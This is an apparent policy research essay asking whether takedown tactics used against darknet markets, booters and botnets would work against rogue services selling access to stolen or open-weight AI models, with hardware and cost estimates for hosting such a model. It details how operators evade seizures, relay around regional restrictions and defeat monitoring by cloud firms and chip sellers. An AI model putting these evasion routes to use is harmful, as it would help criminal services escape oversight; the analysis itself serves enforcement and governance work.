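The earlier seizure of Monopoly Market, which Europol announced in May 2023 together with nearly 300 arrests, gives some reason for optimism. Monopoly had total sales of only about $1.6 million since 2019, but TRM Labs' *Deposits to Western DNMs fall by a third following seizure of Monopoly Market* reports that payments into Western markets dropped by a third. The loss of such a small market can't directly explain that drop, but the arrests could, either because they removed important sellers or because they scared others. After police arrested some sellers on another market, the number of active sellers fell by more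 than migration could explain. The deterrent effect was strongest among small and recent sellers, who had the least invested in the trade.

### Would a model service be easier to replace?

A new market has to attract buyers and sellers at the same time. If a market with 100 sellers and 10,000 buyers reopens with a tenth of each, the number of possible pairings falls from a million to 10,000, and a buyer who wants a particular drug posted from his own country may find no seller. By contrast, a model service that reopens with 1,000 of its 10,000 customers loses nine tenths of its income, which may force it to close, but anyone who finds it gets the same answers as before.

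Reputation also matters less for rogue AI services than for darknet markets. A drug buyer sends money to a stranger and waits for a parcel, so he needs ratings and an administrator who holds the payment until the goods arrive. Someone who pays ten dollars for a chatbot learns within a minute whether it works. Some sellers take the money and deliver nothing, but a customer who loses ten dollars can try another site.

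A model service should therefore be easier for a customer to replace than a market, provided an equivalent service exists. In all but one of the closures that ElBahrawy and colleagues studied, users had at least two other markets to choose from, and those markets sold much the same drugs. Customers of a service that runs a popular open-weight model would be in a similar position. But if only one group held a stolen copy of a leading model, its customers would have no equivalent service until that group reopened, so we can infer little about that case from how quickly drug buyers moved.

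It would also be harder to predict where model customers would go after a closure, because they gain nothing from using the same site and so have less reason to gather in one place. A police force that prepared one trap, as the Dutch did, might catch a smaller share of them.

### Would customers fear a police-run copy?

The Dutch could take over Hansa because its administrators were in Germany, its servers were in Lithuania, and both countries helped. Police couldn't arrest administrators or copy servers in a country that refused to cooperate. But police may not need to capture a model service to impersonate one. They could offer an open-weight model under a familiar name such as WormGPT, which already has imitations, so another would hardly stand out. Unlike a darknet market, the service wouldn't need sellers.

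Such a site would reveal a good deal about its customers. Some drug buyers on Hansa protected themselves by encrypting their addresses so that only the seller could read them. A chatbot needs the unencrypted text of a request to answer it, so whoever runs the service can normally read everything. But users don't have to give a chatbot a postal address, so police might have a detailed record of what someone wanted without knowing who they were, unless the payment or internet connection identified them.

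Fear also depends on what the police can do to the users they identify. In Operation Hyperion, in late 2016, police in several countries wrote to, phoned or visited suspected darknet users, including about 3,000 in Sweden. Bradley and Stringhini found that forum users were mostly unconcerned, because warnings seemed to be the only consequence. Customers of an unlicensed chatbot would probably react similarly if using it isn't a crime where they live. Anyone who had asked it for help with a cyberattack would have much more to worry about.

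The authorities most want to deter that second customer, but frightening him away from paid services may not stop him. He could download an open-weight model and run it on his own computer, much as the stable pairs in Nadini and colleagues' data kept trading without a market. His answers would be weaker than a leading model's, and the police would see none of his requests.

Police running a rogue AI service would have to decide which requests to answer, a new form of the problem raised by the 27,000 sales on Hansa while Dutch police ran it. The Dutch couldn't block a sale without the buyer noticing that his parcel hadn't arrived, but officers running a chatbot could have it give subtly useless answers that an unskilled customer may not recognise as such.

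Kriminal.ai's customers already take a comparable risk, perhaps without knowing it, because xAI handles their ordinary chats and, as an American company, can receive a court order.

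## What happened to botnets and attack-for-hire sites after takedowns?

Many of the attack-for-hire sites ("booters") and botnets that police took down came back, often with less business than before. In the best-measured campaign, against booters in 2022 and 2023, the sites that returned usually did so within a day or two, and attacks worldwide fell for at most about six weeks. Botnets have taken from a few weeks to nine months to reappear. Police have also tried fake booters and search adverts, which cost far less than seizures. One set of adverts may have held down attacks on Britain for about six months.

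### Two waves of seizures

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters (attack-for-hire services), about half of the booters then operating. Prosecutors charged six alleged operators at the same time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Prosecutors in Los Angeles and Alaska Charge 6 Defendants*. American authorities seized 13 more domains on 5 May 2023. Ten of these were new versions of domains seized in December, according to CS Hub's *US government seizes 13 domains linked to DDoS attacks* (2023).

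Vu and colleagues helped the police monitor and rank the booters before the takedowns, which gave the researchers unusually good data. Every Monday for two years, they visited booters, 207 in all, and recorded the number of attacks each site claimed to have carried out. After each seizure, the site's old address led to a warning page that the researchers hosted, so they could log the visits. For the new sites, and for traffic before the seizures, they used estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics company, which rose and fell closely with their own logs where the two overlapped.

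| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Domains seized | 49 | 13 |
| Booters behind them | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median return time | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Mean return time | 66 hours | 50 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to a working site | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Share of seized domains registered in the United States | 88% | 69% |

In May the operators took longer to return, even though they set up sites faster once they had a new domain. They may have waited to see what the police would do next. The numbers are too small for a reliable statistical comparison between the waves.

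Most of the booters that returned after the first wave kept their name and changed only the domain ending, for example from .com to .net. Their operators announced the new address on Telegram, and some gave customers extra days to make up for the interruption. Of the 23 booters that stayed closed, two had operators who said publicly that they were giving up. One operator offered the booter's source code for sale, and another message advertised for freelance programming work.

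### How many customers came back?

The seized domains drew 20,000–25,000 visits a day before the first wave, and the revived sites drew about 5,000 two weeks later. Vu and colleagues report an 80–90% drop in traffic, although these rounded figures give 75–80%.

The study appears to compare the revived sites with all 48 originals, including the 23 that never reopened. If the 25 booters that returned had originally drawn half of the visits, or about 11,000 a day, they lost roughly 55% of their own traffic, and the rest of the fall came from the sites that stayed closed. The study doesn't report visits for each site, so the real split could be quite different. Either way, the booters lost a lot of business after the seizures, but a typical survivor may have lost a smaller share of its customers than the headline figure.

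The logs also show that most customers made little effort. About three quarters of the internet addresses that reached the warning page connected to only one seized booter. Only about 2% of visit sessions came through a public proxy or VPN, which hides the visitor's address, and none came through Tor. Some customers apparently didn't notice the seizures. One user's software kept requesting three-hour attacks from a seized booter for weeks, presumably because nobody had checked whether they were working.

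### Did the number of attacks fall?

The researchers used four sources, because nobody can count every attack. Two are networks of decoy computers made to look like badly configured servers. Booters often bounce their traffic off such servers to make it larger, so the decoys can record who the target was. The third source is alerts from customers of Netscout, a company that sells protection against attacks. The fourth is the booters' own attack counts, which may be too high but should still show a sudden change.

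| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | Estimated effect of the first wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (decoys) | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | No significant change |
| AmpPot (decoys) | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | No significant change |
| Netscout, attacks using UDP | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | No significant change |
| Booters' own counters | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | No significant change |

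Booters favour UDP, a simple way of sending internet traffic. Attacks using TCP, Netscout's other main category, showed no significant change, which suggests that the seizures affected booters in particular. The estimated effects are converted from coefficients in the study's statistical models, which allow for the long-term trend and the time of year. The estimates are quite uncertain, and the true fall for Hopscotch could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 62%.

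The effect of the first wave is harder to judge because the seizures came close to Christmas. In the same models, attacks also fell around Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown, by an estimated 37% in the Hopscotch data and 18% in Netscout's UDP data. Those falls are about as large as the ones after the seizures. But the other two sources show no significant fall in 2021, while all four show one in 2022. The seizures therefore probably did reduce attacks, but by less than the 20–40% reported for the whole period, which the researchers treat as an upper limit for the same reason.

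Attacks were back to normal by February 2023. New, smaller booters accounted for the recovery, unlike after the December 2018 seizures, when one of the largest surviving booters absorbed the lost business.

Estimates differ on how long the 2018 operation reduced attacks. Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, found that attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks, while Vu and colleagues describe a recovery in about six weeks. Some of the difference may come from how each team decided when the effect had ended.

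### Why did the second wave do so little?

The police had much less traffic to remove in the second wave. Nine of the 11 booters targeted had survived the first wave, and by then all the revived sites together drew about 5,000 visits a day. Permanently closing every revived site would have removed only a fifth to a quarter as much traffic as the police targeted in December.

The two largest booters also stayed open through both waves of takedowns, and by their own counts they carried out more than half of all attacks. The police had left one booter out of the takedowns because a test attack didn't work, and another because its domain and servers were outside the United States. Vu and colleagues don't say whether these two were the largest.

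The remaining operators were also more committed, since those most willing to quit had done so after the first wave, and they were better prepared. The nine booters that lost their domains twice typically had a site working an hour after registering a new domain. Visits to sites that had come back after the first wave fell by 70% in May but recovered within two weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only weakly committed operators, or that it might take many more waves to make the others quit, but two waves are too few to tell which explanation is right.

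### Fake booters and search adverts

Before the first wave, Britain's National Crime Agency set up several fake booter websites. After registering, people saw a warning that buying attacks is illegal, and a few received a visit from an officer. The agency mainly wanted customers to stop trusting booters, whereas the Dutch police had used the Hansa market to collect evidence.

The fake sites received 7,001 visits in about two months. On their busiest day, 30 December, they drew about a third as many visits as the seized and revived booters combined. Interest faded after about a week. The agency revealed the operation in March 2023, and some forum users warned others to stay away from booters altogether. Vu and colleagues noticed more fear of arrest on the forum than five years earlier. They can't say how many attacks the fake sites prevented, because the seizures happened at the same time.

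The evidence for adverts is somewhat better. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the agency paid Google to show a warning to people in Britain who searched for booters. Collier and colleagues compared the number of attacks on British and American targets, assuming that most attackers choose targets in their own country. They set both series to 100 in June 2016 and measured how steeply each rose.

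| Target country | Slope during 2017 | Slope while the adverts ran |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| United States | 5.3 | 6.8 |

Attacks on Britain stopped growing during the agency's advertising campaign, while attacks on the United States grew faster. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues. The number of attacks on Britain stayed flat until August 2018, then jumped and began rising again. The effect therefore lasted a month or two longer than the adverts, but the agency would probably have had to keep paying for them to maintain it.

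This is one campaign in one country, and a court case could explain part of the result. A British court sentenced a 19-year-old over the booter vDOS on 19 December 2017, just before the adverts began. Collier and colleagues estimate that the case affected British attacks for three weeks, so it probably can't account on its own for six months of flat attack numbers. Later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. American and Dutch authorities nevertheless launched new search adverts in April 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*.

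An intervention that took even less effort had the longest worldwide effect that Collier and colleagues found. In October 2016 the owner of Hack Forums, the discussion site where booters advertised most, closed its booter section after a phone call with an FBI agent. Attacks fell by about 30% for 13 weeks. The closure followed the arrest of vDOS's alleged operators and two very large attacks that had drawn attention to the forum, so we can't credit the drop to the phone call alone. But it suggests that booters depend heavily on places where customers can hear about them.

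### How police take control of a botnet

The devices in a botnet usually get their instructions from a command server. Investigators can seize that server, which may also give them the operator's records. They can instead have a registry redirect the domain names that the malware looks up, so that infected devices contact the investigators' own machine, called a sinkhole. The sinkhole cuts the devices off from the operator and shows investigators roughly how many there are.

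The malware stays on victims' devices after either measure, so an operator who can reach those devices another way can regain control of them. The operators of the Mariposa botnet did this after investigators took control of its servers in December 2009, and they attacked several internet providers.

Investigators can prevent this by removing the malware, sometimes by sending the infected devices an update that deletes it. Because this alters other people's computers, they normally need a court's permission. Without such an update, they depend on the victims and their internet providers to clean up. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used sinkhole data to follow the Conficker botnet for six years and found that huge numbers of machines stayed infected despite large clean-up campaigns.

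### Which methods worked best against spam botnets?

In *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues compared 12 takedowns between 2008 and 2013. Their data came from a domain that existed only to receive spam and collected more than 127 billion messages over a decade. For each of 260 internet providers in 60 countries, they calculated the share of customers with a machine sending spam. They then built a model that predicted each week's share mainly from the previous week's, and measured how far the actual share departed from the prediction after a takedown.

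| Takedown | Method | Change in first week | Change after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | Disconnection | −17% | +45% |
| Mariposa, 2009 | Taking over the command servers remotely | +36% | +35% |
| Waledac, 2010 | Cutting communications | Not significant | −4% |
| Bredolab, 2010 | Seizure and arrest | −12% | −17% |
| Rustock, 2011 | Seizure | −20% | −14% |
| Virut, 2013 | Cutting communications | −22% | +114% |

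Six of the 12 takedowns reduced spam in the first week, but only those of Waledac, Bredolab and Rustock were followed by lower spam levels after six weeks. The two with the largest lasting effect both involved physically seizing servers. That is a reason to prefer seizure where it's possible, but two cases can't establish that seizure caused the effect. Police may be able to seize servers only when they have already investigated a botnet thoroughly, and that investigation could explain the difference.

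The large increases are even harder to interpret. Virut's takedown is unlikely to have more than doubled spam by itself, and spam from a single provider sometimes rose several hundredfold in a week for no known reason. The McColo result also conflicts with the earlier measurements, which showed spam taking about four months to recover. The data came from a single collection point, which may have received an unusual mix of spam. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that their data might reflect only a few unsophisticated gangs.

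The study also found that a successful takedown could leave some countries worse off. Six weeks after the Bredolab operation, the share of Czech customers whose machines sent spam had nearly doubled. Operators may have replaced lost machines by infecting new ones elsewhere, although the study couldn't confirm this.

Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Marked for Disruption*, used records of downloads by 12 million customers of the security company Symantec to study how three malware operations responded when authorities targeted them in late 2015. Dridex became more active while the authorities were redirecting its traffic. Dorkbot showed no clear change. Upatre, which had installed malware for a gang that Russian police raided in Moscow, moved to different servers over several months. The researchers had little information about what the authorities did, so they couldn't tell which changes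 were reactions to it.

### Emotet, Lumma and Operation Endgame

Recent operations have combined several of these methods. Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. On 27 January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers and redirected the infected computers to machines under police control. They also sent an update set to delete the malware on 25 April. Emotet returned in mid-November, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing new copies of it. Emotet's operators had to rebuild their network almost from nothing, but did so quickly because TrickBot's operators already had access to thousands of computers.

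Lumma is a password-stealing program that its developers rent to other criminals by the month. In May 2025 Microsoft and several governments took about 2,300 of its domains. On 19 May American authorities seized two of the sites where customers logged in. The operators announced three replacements the next day, and the authorities seized those on 21 May. But Lumma was active again within weeks, and by July the security company Trend Micro was seeing nearly as many attacks as before. Activity fell again in the autumn after someone, apparently a rival, published personal details of alleged members. Many customers then moved to competing products.

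Operation Endgame is a series of international actions against malware that gives criminals their first access to a victim's computer. The first round, in May 2024, took down more than 100 servers and led to four arrests. The second, in May 2025, took down about 300 servers and led to arrest warrants for 20 people. In a third round that November, police took down more than 1,000 servers, most of which belonged to a password stealer called Rhadamanthys and two other operations.

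| Malware | Takedown | First reported return | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | January 2021 | November 2021 | Nine and a half months |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | December 2023 | Three and a half months |
| Bumblebee | May 2024 (Endgame) | October 2024 | Five months |
| Lumma | May 2025 | Within weeks | Under two months to near its old level |
| DanaBot | May 2025 (Endgame) | November 2025 | Six months |

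Except for Lumma, these dates show when researchers first noticed new activity, not when the business had recovered. Qakbot and Bumblebee reappeared in small campaigns. Police targeted both again in the second round of Endgame, so they evidently didn't think either had been shut down for good.

Lumma probably returned fastest because the takedown left its developers free, and its customers, who could infect new victims themselves, wanted to keep using it. Emotet's operators, by contrast, had lost both their servers and their infected machines. A rogue model service would be more like Lumma, since it would have no infected machines to lose. Its operators could reopen as soon as they had a website and either a working copy of the model or access to someone else's.

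### NetNut, Popa and NightmareStresser

On 2 July 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of domains connected with NetNut, which rented out other people's home internet connections. Customers could send traffic through a stranger's television box to make it appear to come from an ordinary household. Krebs (2026), in *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*, reports that the connections came from Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices whose owners had given little or no consent. NetNut belongs to Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed in New York. Alarum had disputed that NetNut was a botnet, but promised after the seizure to cooperate with the police.

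*FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that some observers initially thought the FBI had seized the wrong domain, because its notice appeared on netnut.com while the company's main sales site, netnut.io, stayed online for a while. Others replied that the operation had hit the servers controlling the network's devices, which mattered more. Google also disabled accounts that NetNut used to control the devices, and estimated that the operation had removed millions of them from the network.

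NetNut had gained customers when Google disrupted its biggest competitor, IPIDEA, in January. Google then saw IPIDEA recover by buying capacity from other networks and selling it under its own name. Customers might have noticed little change, even though the original network was badly damaged. Google concluded that a lasting disruption would have to target several connected suppliers. Nobody seems to have published a count since July that would show whether NetNut has recovered the same way.

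A rogue model service that lost its machines could recover in a similar way, by passing customers' requests to another rogue service while keeping its own name, prices and website.

The booter NightmareStresser survived for years after losing a domain. American authorities seized that domain in 2022 and two more on 15 September 2026, according to Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *NightmareStresser group responsible for thousands of DDOS attacks has domains seized*. Greig cites an estimate of more than 550,000 users. Markovic (2026), in *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services*, quotes an official figure of hundreds of thousands of actual or attempted attacks since 2022. The Justice Department declined to say whether anyone had been arrested.

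The September seizure followed a larger operation in April 2026, when authorities in more than 20 countries seized over 50 domains, arrested four people and identified about 75,000 users. There appear to be no public, independent measurements of attacks or visitors after either operation. Without them, it is hard to tell from the number of seized domains whether the police are doing better than they did in 2023.

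Arrests may be the more important change. In an earlier operation, Polish police arrested four alleged administrators, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown* notes that several of them had run sites that American authorities had already seized. Those seizures hadn't stopped them, but they lived in a country where the police could arrest them.

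### What would carry over to a model service?

Booters are the closest well-measured parallel to a rogue model service because both are subscription websites with machines behind them. A model service that lost only its domain would still have its machines, so it could probably reopen within a day or two, as booters did.

It's less clear that half the operators would quit. Many people who run booters began as customers, and most booters earn very little. In a talk about their study, Collier and colleagues described maintaining the servers as tedious, low-status work. A small reseller of somebody else's chatbot might give up for the same reasons. An operator in an uncooperative jurisdiction who had paid for expensive machines would have less to fear and would lose more by stopping.

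How many visitors a service loses after a takedown depends heavily on who its customers are. Police believe many booter users are minors, and many users wrongly think buying an attack is legal. Suppose the model service Ash has 9,000 casual customers and 1,000 determined ones. After a takedown, a tenth of the casual customers and four fifths of the determined ones find the new address. Ash keeps 1,700 customers and loses 83%, much like the booters. If its competitor Birch has only 500 casual customers and 1,000 determined ones, the same return rates leave it with 850 customers, a loss of 43%. Each service still has 800 determined customers, although the takedown of Ash looks almost twice as effective.

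Attacks could recover within six weeks only because other booters were available. Their recovery, like the quick recovery of darknet trade, is therefore little evidence of what would happen after the shutdown of a service with the only stolen copy of a leading model.

Police can run adverts without help from the country where the service operates, which is an advantage over seizures. British police could show a warning to British customers of a Russian chatbot, just as they did to customers of booters. But the booter adverts were aimed at young people who might not have known they were about to commit a crime. If using an unlicensed model is legal where the customer lives, the police can't truthfully threaten prosecution for it. A customer who wants the model's help with a cyberattack already knows the attack is illegal, so he would learn nothing new from the advert.

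## What does a model service need that a website does not, and who could withhold it?

A service that runs its own copy of a large model needs AI chips with enough memory to hold the weights. For one of the strongest open-weight models, that means a single server with eight chips, which could serve a few thousand casual customers and would use about as much power as two or three home car chargers. The weights fit on one disk and take 21 minutes to copy over a fast connection, so police who seize the chips can't be sure they have removed every copy of the model. A developer can cut off a reseller of its model anywhere in the world. Cloud companies and chip sellers have more trouble identifying a small rogue service because it looks like any other customer. Their checks would become much more useful once a service needed several dozen servers.

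### How many chips does one copy need?

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a convenient example because anyone can download its weights and several companies have measured how it runs. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that it ranked third for overall intelligence in July 2026, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Moonshot has since released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). According to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), the successor's file is the same size and runs on the same kind of server, so the arithmetic below applies to both models.

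K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored in 4 bits, or half a byte, each, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. At that size, the parameters would take up 1,400 gigabytes (GB). The actual file is 1,561 GB, according to Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips. A little over half of the difference comes from a scaling number that the format adds for every 32 parameters. The rest comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stores more precisely.

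All of this has to be in the chips' memory at once. K3 uses only about 104 billion parameters to produce each token (a piece of text, typically shorter than a word), but the next token may need different parameters.

Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 GB of memory, according to vLLM (2026), a project that develops software for running models. The model's weights take up 1,561 GB, enough to fill 5.4 of these chips. The service also needs memory for conversations in progress, so vLLM's setup guide, *Kimi K3*, specifies at least eight chips of the closely related GB300 type. Eight chips have 2,304 GB, which leaves 743 GB for conversations.

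Older chips can run the model, but it takes more of them. Hyperstack says the official instructions call for 16 B200s instead of eight B300s. Hyperstack itself ran the model on 32 H100s, with 80 GB of memory each, for $64 an hour, or $46,080 for a 30-day month. Eight B300s would cost $13,018 to $17,280 for the same period at the rates of $2.26 to $3.00 per chip-hour in SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*.

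A weaker model needs far less memory. The seller of Luciferus, the chatbot that may run on Qwen, claimed it had 120 billion parameters. At half a byte each, the parameters would take up 60 GB and fit on one H100.

### How many customers could one server handle?

SemiAnalysis measured 6,083 tokens per second on each B300 when every user receives 50 tokens per second, so a server with eight chips would process 48,664. That total includes both the text the model reads and the text it writes, and the test used coding tasks, which involve a lot of reading. If the model writes a tenth of those tokens, or about 4,866 per second, the server can produce about 97 answers at the same time.

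At any moment, few of a chatbot's customers are waiting for an answer. Suppose each customer asks 20 questions a day and each answer takes 2,000 tokens, including reasoning that the customer may not see. Each answer takes 40 seconds, so a customer uses the server for 800 seconds a day, or 0.93% of the time. If demand at the busiest hour is three times the average, 2.8% of customers are waiting for an answer at any moment in that hour, and the server can handle about 3,500 customers.

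The estimate is rough. If only a twentieth of the tokens are written, the number of customers halves. If the operators accept 30 tokens per second for each user, the number of customers rises to about 4,500. Just 97 customers who each kept an agent working day and night would fill the server.

Still, one server could handle the hypothetical service's 2,000 customers, or the 2,300 active users that Kriminal.ai claims. After renting eight B300s, the hypothetical service would have only $2,720 to $6,982 of its $20,000 monthly income left for everything else.

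### A service a thousand times larger

The table assumes that a server costs $500,000, that it draws 15 kilowatts (kW) at full load, and that cooling adds another third.

| | One server | A thousand servers |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 8 | 8,000 |
| Power, with cooling | 20 kW | 20,000 kW |
| Price if bought | $500,000 | $500 million |
| Rent per month | $13,018–17,280 | $13–17 million |
| Casual customers | 3,500 | 3.5 million |
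| Time to copy the weights to every server at 10 gigabits per second | 21 minutes | About 3.5 hours |

Copying time grows slowly with the number of servers because each server that has received the weights can pass them on. The number of copies doubles every 21 minutes, so one copy becomes 1,024 after ten doublings, or 3.5 hours.

One server is easy to overlook because it fits in an ordinary office building and many small companies buy or rent one. A thousand servers would use as much electricity as roughly 16,000 American homes, and an order for their 8,000 chips would attract any seller's attention.

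A service becomes conspicuous somewhere in between. One possible marker is the European Union's requirement that data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment report their energy use (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). At 15 kW each, 34 servers would pass that mark. The same paper, *Governing Through the Cloud*, also proposes closer checks on customers whose computing costs tens of millions of dollars or more. A service with about 50 to 65 servers would spend $10 million a year on rent. Both markers therefore suggest a threshold of several dozen servers, enough for roughly 120,000 to 230,000 casual customers.

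I think chip purchases are a more reliable signal than power use. The European rule applies to whoever runs the data centre, so 34 servers inside a much larger building would not stand out, and an uncooperative jurisdiction has no duty to share its figures. The servers can also be spread across several sites, because each group of eight chips holds a complete copy of the model. (Training is different, because thousands of chips have to work on the same calculation.) A service could therefore become very large without using much power at any one site, but it would still need 8,000 chips.

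### Seizing chips and seizing weights

Copying the weights would hardly delay a model service's return after a takedown. A connection of 10 gigabits per second copies a 1,561 GB file in 21 minutes, and one of 1 gigabit per second takes three and a half hours. Hyperstack's copy began answering 11 minutes after the company started the software. Operators with a backup, a suitable machine and the faster connection could therefore have the model running again in about half an hour. By comparison, the booters that came back after the seizures of December 2022 took a median of 19 hours.

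Seizing the server could delay a rogue model service a great deal. The operators would lose $500,000 of hardware, whereas a disk big enough for the weights costs a few hundred dollars at most. Operators who can rent replacement chips the same day lose mainly money, but those who live where such chips are scarce could be offline for months. Export controls can make chips scarce, so seizures and export controls reinforce each other.

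A seizure cannot prove that every copy of a model is gone. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. Even a developer that had deleted every copy could not prove it to another country. Police who seize a criminal's disks have the same problem, because they can't know whether other disks hold copies.

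How much this matters depends on where the service gets its model.

| | Open weights | Stolen weights | Resold access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the weights | Anyone who downloaded them | The developer, the thieves and anyone they shared with | The developer |
| Can the developer switch it off? | No | No | Yes |
| What operators need after a seizure | New chips and a fresh download | New chips and a surviving backup | A new website and a working account |
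| What customers can use instead | The same model elsewhere | Perhaps nothing as good | Another reseller |

Hunting for copies might make sense only if the weights were stolen. Barnett thinks authorities might stop the spread while only a small group holds the weights, although they could hardly verify that they had succeeded.

Preventing the theft looks more promising. If a developer limited the traffic leaving the machines that store its weights to 10 megabits per second, a file the size of K3 would take more than 14 days to get out, giving security staff time to notice. Developers might also build models that run only on particular hardware, so a stolen copy would be useless elsewhere. But *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) puts this idea in its lowest category of readiness, for technology without a working prototype.

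### What can the developer of a resold model do?

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer that runs a model on its own machines can block particular users, limit how many answers they get, remove features, forbid certain uses or withdraw the model altogether. The paper adds that such restrictions are largely unenforceable for open models, because the developer doesn't run the copies.

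*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor or control inference, 15 of which use technology that at least one major provider already runs commercially. These 15 include tracing requests to an account, limiting how fast an account can send them, and controlling access customer by customer. The assessment is based mainly on documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had published by May 2026.

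That rating means only that the technology exists. Tracing a request to an account doesn't establish who opened the account. Anthropic collects identity documents in some cases, but Ansari distinguishes this from the full identity checks a regulator might demand. The logs may also be gone by the time a formal request from a foreign police force arrives, which can take three months. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days.

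A developer could recognise a careless reseller quite easily. The same jailbreak prompt might open thousands of requests, or one account might ask for a recipe in Portuguese and malware in Russian within the same minute. But plenty of legitimate businesses also pass on questions from thousands of strangers, so the developer has to look at the content of the requests to tell them apart, which raises privacy problems.

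The developer can cut off customers in more places than any other supplier can. xAI, for example, can close an account without anyone's permission, even if the owner lives in an uncooperative jurisdiction. Restricting a model to certain countries adds less protection than one might expect, because users can send requests through a relay in a permitted country, as Storm-2139 did.

The main weakness is that the reseller can open another account or move to another developer, and a group like Storm-2139 can steal more keys.

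### What can a cloud company see?

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments treat companies that rent out chips somewhat like banks. The companies would keep records of their customers, verify who they are and what they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. Cloud companies already have much of this information. They have billing details and can measure how heavily a customer uses the hardware. They can probably tell from this data whether a large customer is training a model or running one.

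A cloud company hosting a rogue model service would see a customer running inference on eight chips around the clock, as many ordinary companies do. It couldn't tell which model was running without looking at the customer's code or data. It could close the account immediately if somebody gave it a reason to, but nothing in its own records would distinguish this customer from the others.

Hardware that produces a signed statement of what it is running could fill this gap. Ansari estimates that the technique is two to three years from general use for inference, mainly because providers haven't built it into their products. A law could then require large cloud companies to run only approved models and to keep proof that they did. The proof would be of little use if the cloud company were itself part of the scheme.

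The 2024 proposal also wasn't meant for services this small. Heim and colleagues wanted to spare ordinary customers the burden, and one server costs only $156,000 to $207,000 a year to rent. To catch a service with 3,500 customers, a government would have to lower the threshold by a factor of about 50 and then check a very large number of innocent businesses.

American law has moved in the opposite direction. Executive Order 14110, from 2023, was meant to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained very powerful models. The Department of Commerce proposed detailed rules in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later, and no final rules seem to have followed. The original plan required reports only about training. Ansari finds that the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act also does not address inference.

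An American rule of this kind could cover an American company's data centres in other countries, but not a Russian or Chinese competitor. Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, since customers could otherwise move to somewhere less strict. MaxiDed's merchants found servers at hundreds of companies, but a model service would need only one company that owned the right chips and did little to check its customers, or a reseller to act as an intermediary.

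### What can a chip seller withhold?

A chip seller knows who placed an order, how many chips they bought and where to deliver them, but not what the chips will run. The advantage of working through chip sellers is that there are very few of them. Barnett notes that a small number of factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, so governments could count new chips at the factory. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors.

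The main existing check is export control. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and also bans such sales to Russia. The policy on China has changed repeatedly, and in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful older chip, to approved Chinese customers. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so two servers with eight chips each would have enough memory for Kimi K3.

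Smugglers get many chips past the controls. Grunewald and Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they could run 4,375 copies of K3 in Hyperstack's arrangement, which uses 32 chips per copy. Controls that let this many chips through can still limit how many large services a country supports, but they can't reliably prevent a small one.

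A location check could help find chips after they are sold. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the chip is supposed to be in Singapore and no server near Singapore gets a quick reply, the seller knows something is wrong.

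Barnett, Scher and Abecassis gave location tracking built into the hardware their lowest readiness rating in 2025. In December 2025, Nvidia announced software for locating its chips, but customers choose whether to install it. Barnett argues that a location check must be always on and tamper-resistant, because one the owner can disable doesn't show where an unauthorised chip is. He recommends requiring such a check in the next generation of chips, which would leave out those already in use. Even a perfect location check would not show whether a chip in a permitted country was running a forbidden model.

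No single seller can withhold all the chips that can run a model either. AMD's MI355X also runs Kimi K3, at 1,622 tokens per second compared with 6,083 for Nvidia's B300, according to SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*. AMD is subject to American law, as Nvidia is, but Washington can't stop the Chinese company Huawei from selling its own AI chips.

Refusing to sell chips also wouldn't stop a service that already has its machines, since chips keep working without their maker's consent. Over time, though, the operators would find it harder to expand and to replace hardware that broke or that police seized.

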